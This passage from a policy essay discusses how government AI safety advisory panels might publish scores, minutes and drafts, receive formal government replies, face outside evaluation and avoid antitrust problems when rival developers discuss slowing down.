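The panels should publish the scores, the uncertainty around them and the break-even weight, and leave the weights and the floor to elected officials. An expert on computer security may know better than a minister how often a safeguard fails, but has no special knowledge of how much risk the public should accept for a given gain in national income. Voters also can't remove an expert who chooses badly.

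Publication also makes the minister's choice visible. A minister who picks B after seeing these scores has in effect either given safety less than 57% of the weight or rejected the scores, and has to defend that decision. If the panels had recommended B, the minister could have called it the experts' decision.

NICE, the British body that assesses new medicines, is one example. Its committees estimate what a medicine costs for each extra year of healthy life, and for a long time they generally accepted up to £20,000–30,000. In December 2025 the government announced that it would raise the range to £25,000–35,000 as part of a trade deal with the United States, after drug companies had pressed for higher prices. Leaving the threshold to politicians didn't keep industry out of the decision, but it let everyone see how far the threshold had moved and who had moved it, and nobody altered the estimates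 for particular medicines.

Some officials will dislike this and prefer a recommendation that shields them from blame. Others will fairly object that two numbers leave out a lot, such as who gets the jobs and who bears the risk. The panels can describe those effects in words, and a minister can weigh them too.

### Minutes, drafts and the government's reply

Publishing everything that members say may make them more careful without making them more open. Members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee learned in 1993 that tapes of their meetings existed and that the public would eventually read the transcripts. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) compared meetings before and after this discovery and found that less experienced members came better prepared and cited more data, but engaged less with their colleagues' arguments. The three researchers judged the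 overall effect to be positive.

An AI panel could publish minutes within a few weeks of each meeting, setting out the arguments without naming speakers, along with each member's final position. Full transcripts could follow after perhaps a year. The Federal Reserve waits five years to release its transcripts, by which time advice on frontier AI would be largely out of date.

The panel should publish its drafts too, along with the comments on them and its replies. The UN's climate panel does this, and scientists working on the first part of its latest assessment had to deal with over 78,000 comments. A small AI panel would need page limits, or well-funded companies could overwhelm it with comments. It should also log private requests for changes, including those it refuses. Such a log would have shown how much developers got from the drafters of the EU code.

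Publishing a panel's report does little if the government can ignore it. When a presidential advisory committee issues a public report, American law gives the president a year to tell Congress what he proposes to do about it or why he will do nothing. The British government must reply each year to a progress report from its Climate Change Committee. A year is too long for frontier AI. The US transport secretary has only 90 days to answer crash investigators' recommendations. A similar duty for AI should require the government to answer each recommendation separately and state the weights it gave safety and competitiveness, or the floor it set.

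A ministry required to reply to the panel can still disagree with its advice, or fill the reply with promises to consider things. Havas and Weber warn that such advice is no substitute for policy decisions and actions. If parliament receives the report on the same day as the minister, its members can press for a proper answer.

Fixed, staggered terms give members some protection from a minister who dislikes their findings. If 15 members serve three-year terms and five leave every year, a new government can replace only five in its first year and needs a second round of appointments to get a majority. Members' technical knowledge may be out of date by their third year, so the panel should be able to call specialists with more current knowledge as witnesses.

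The government should also set aside money at the start for an outside evaluation by people who neither designed the panel nor hope to sit on the next one. They could compare the panel's estimates with what happened, and its drafts with what companies requested. An evaluator who reports while the panel is still sitting can get mistakes corrected. In May 2026, for example, METR found that an earlier Anthropic report hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, and then updated its review to reflect changes the company planned to make.

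### When rivals discuss slowing down

A panel that considers slower development has a legal problem if competing developers take part. Antitrust law forbids rivals to agree to limit competition, and an agreement to delay better products could break that law even if the motive is safety. Such an agreement could also serve the leading companies' interests, since they may save money and keep their market positions if they stop competing to release better products first.

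On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow down. The alleged agreement was made largely on 12 September, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for a slowdown and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies needn't wait for an exemption to begin the work.

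The subscribers don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). According to Fortune, they also accept companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They object to private agreements between companies, and public statements of support may not amount to one.

American courts generally protect companies' joint attempts to persuade the government, even when the companies want a rule that would hurt their competitors. But in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring weren't immune from antitrust law, because they had packed a private fire-safety association with their own supporters. They had recruited 230 people to join and vote against approving plastic pipes, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. An official panel that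 only advises is in a safer position, but its status wouldn't protect a side agreement that companies made during a break.

The safest arrangement is for staff to question each developer separately about its plans and the likely cost of a delay. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in one exercise, which shows that rivals will sometimes give the same outside reviewer access. Joint meetings could then cover rules the government might impose on all developers, with an official in the chair and a competition lawyer in the room. Developers shouldn't exchange launch dates, prices or training schedules at these meetings.

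Clear guidance from competition authorities would also help, because without it a developer could cite antitrust law as a reason to tell a panel nothing.
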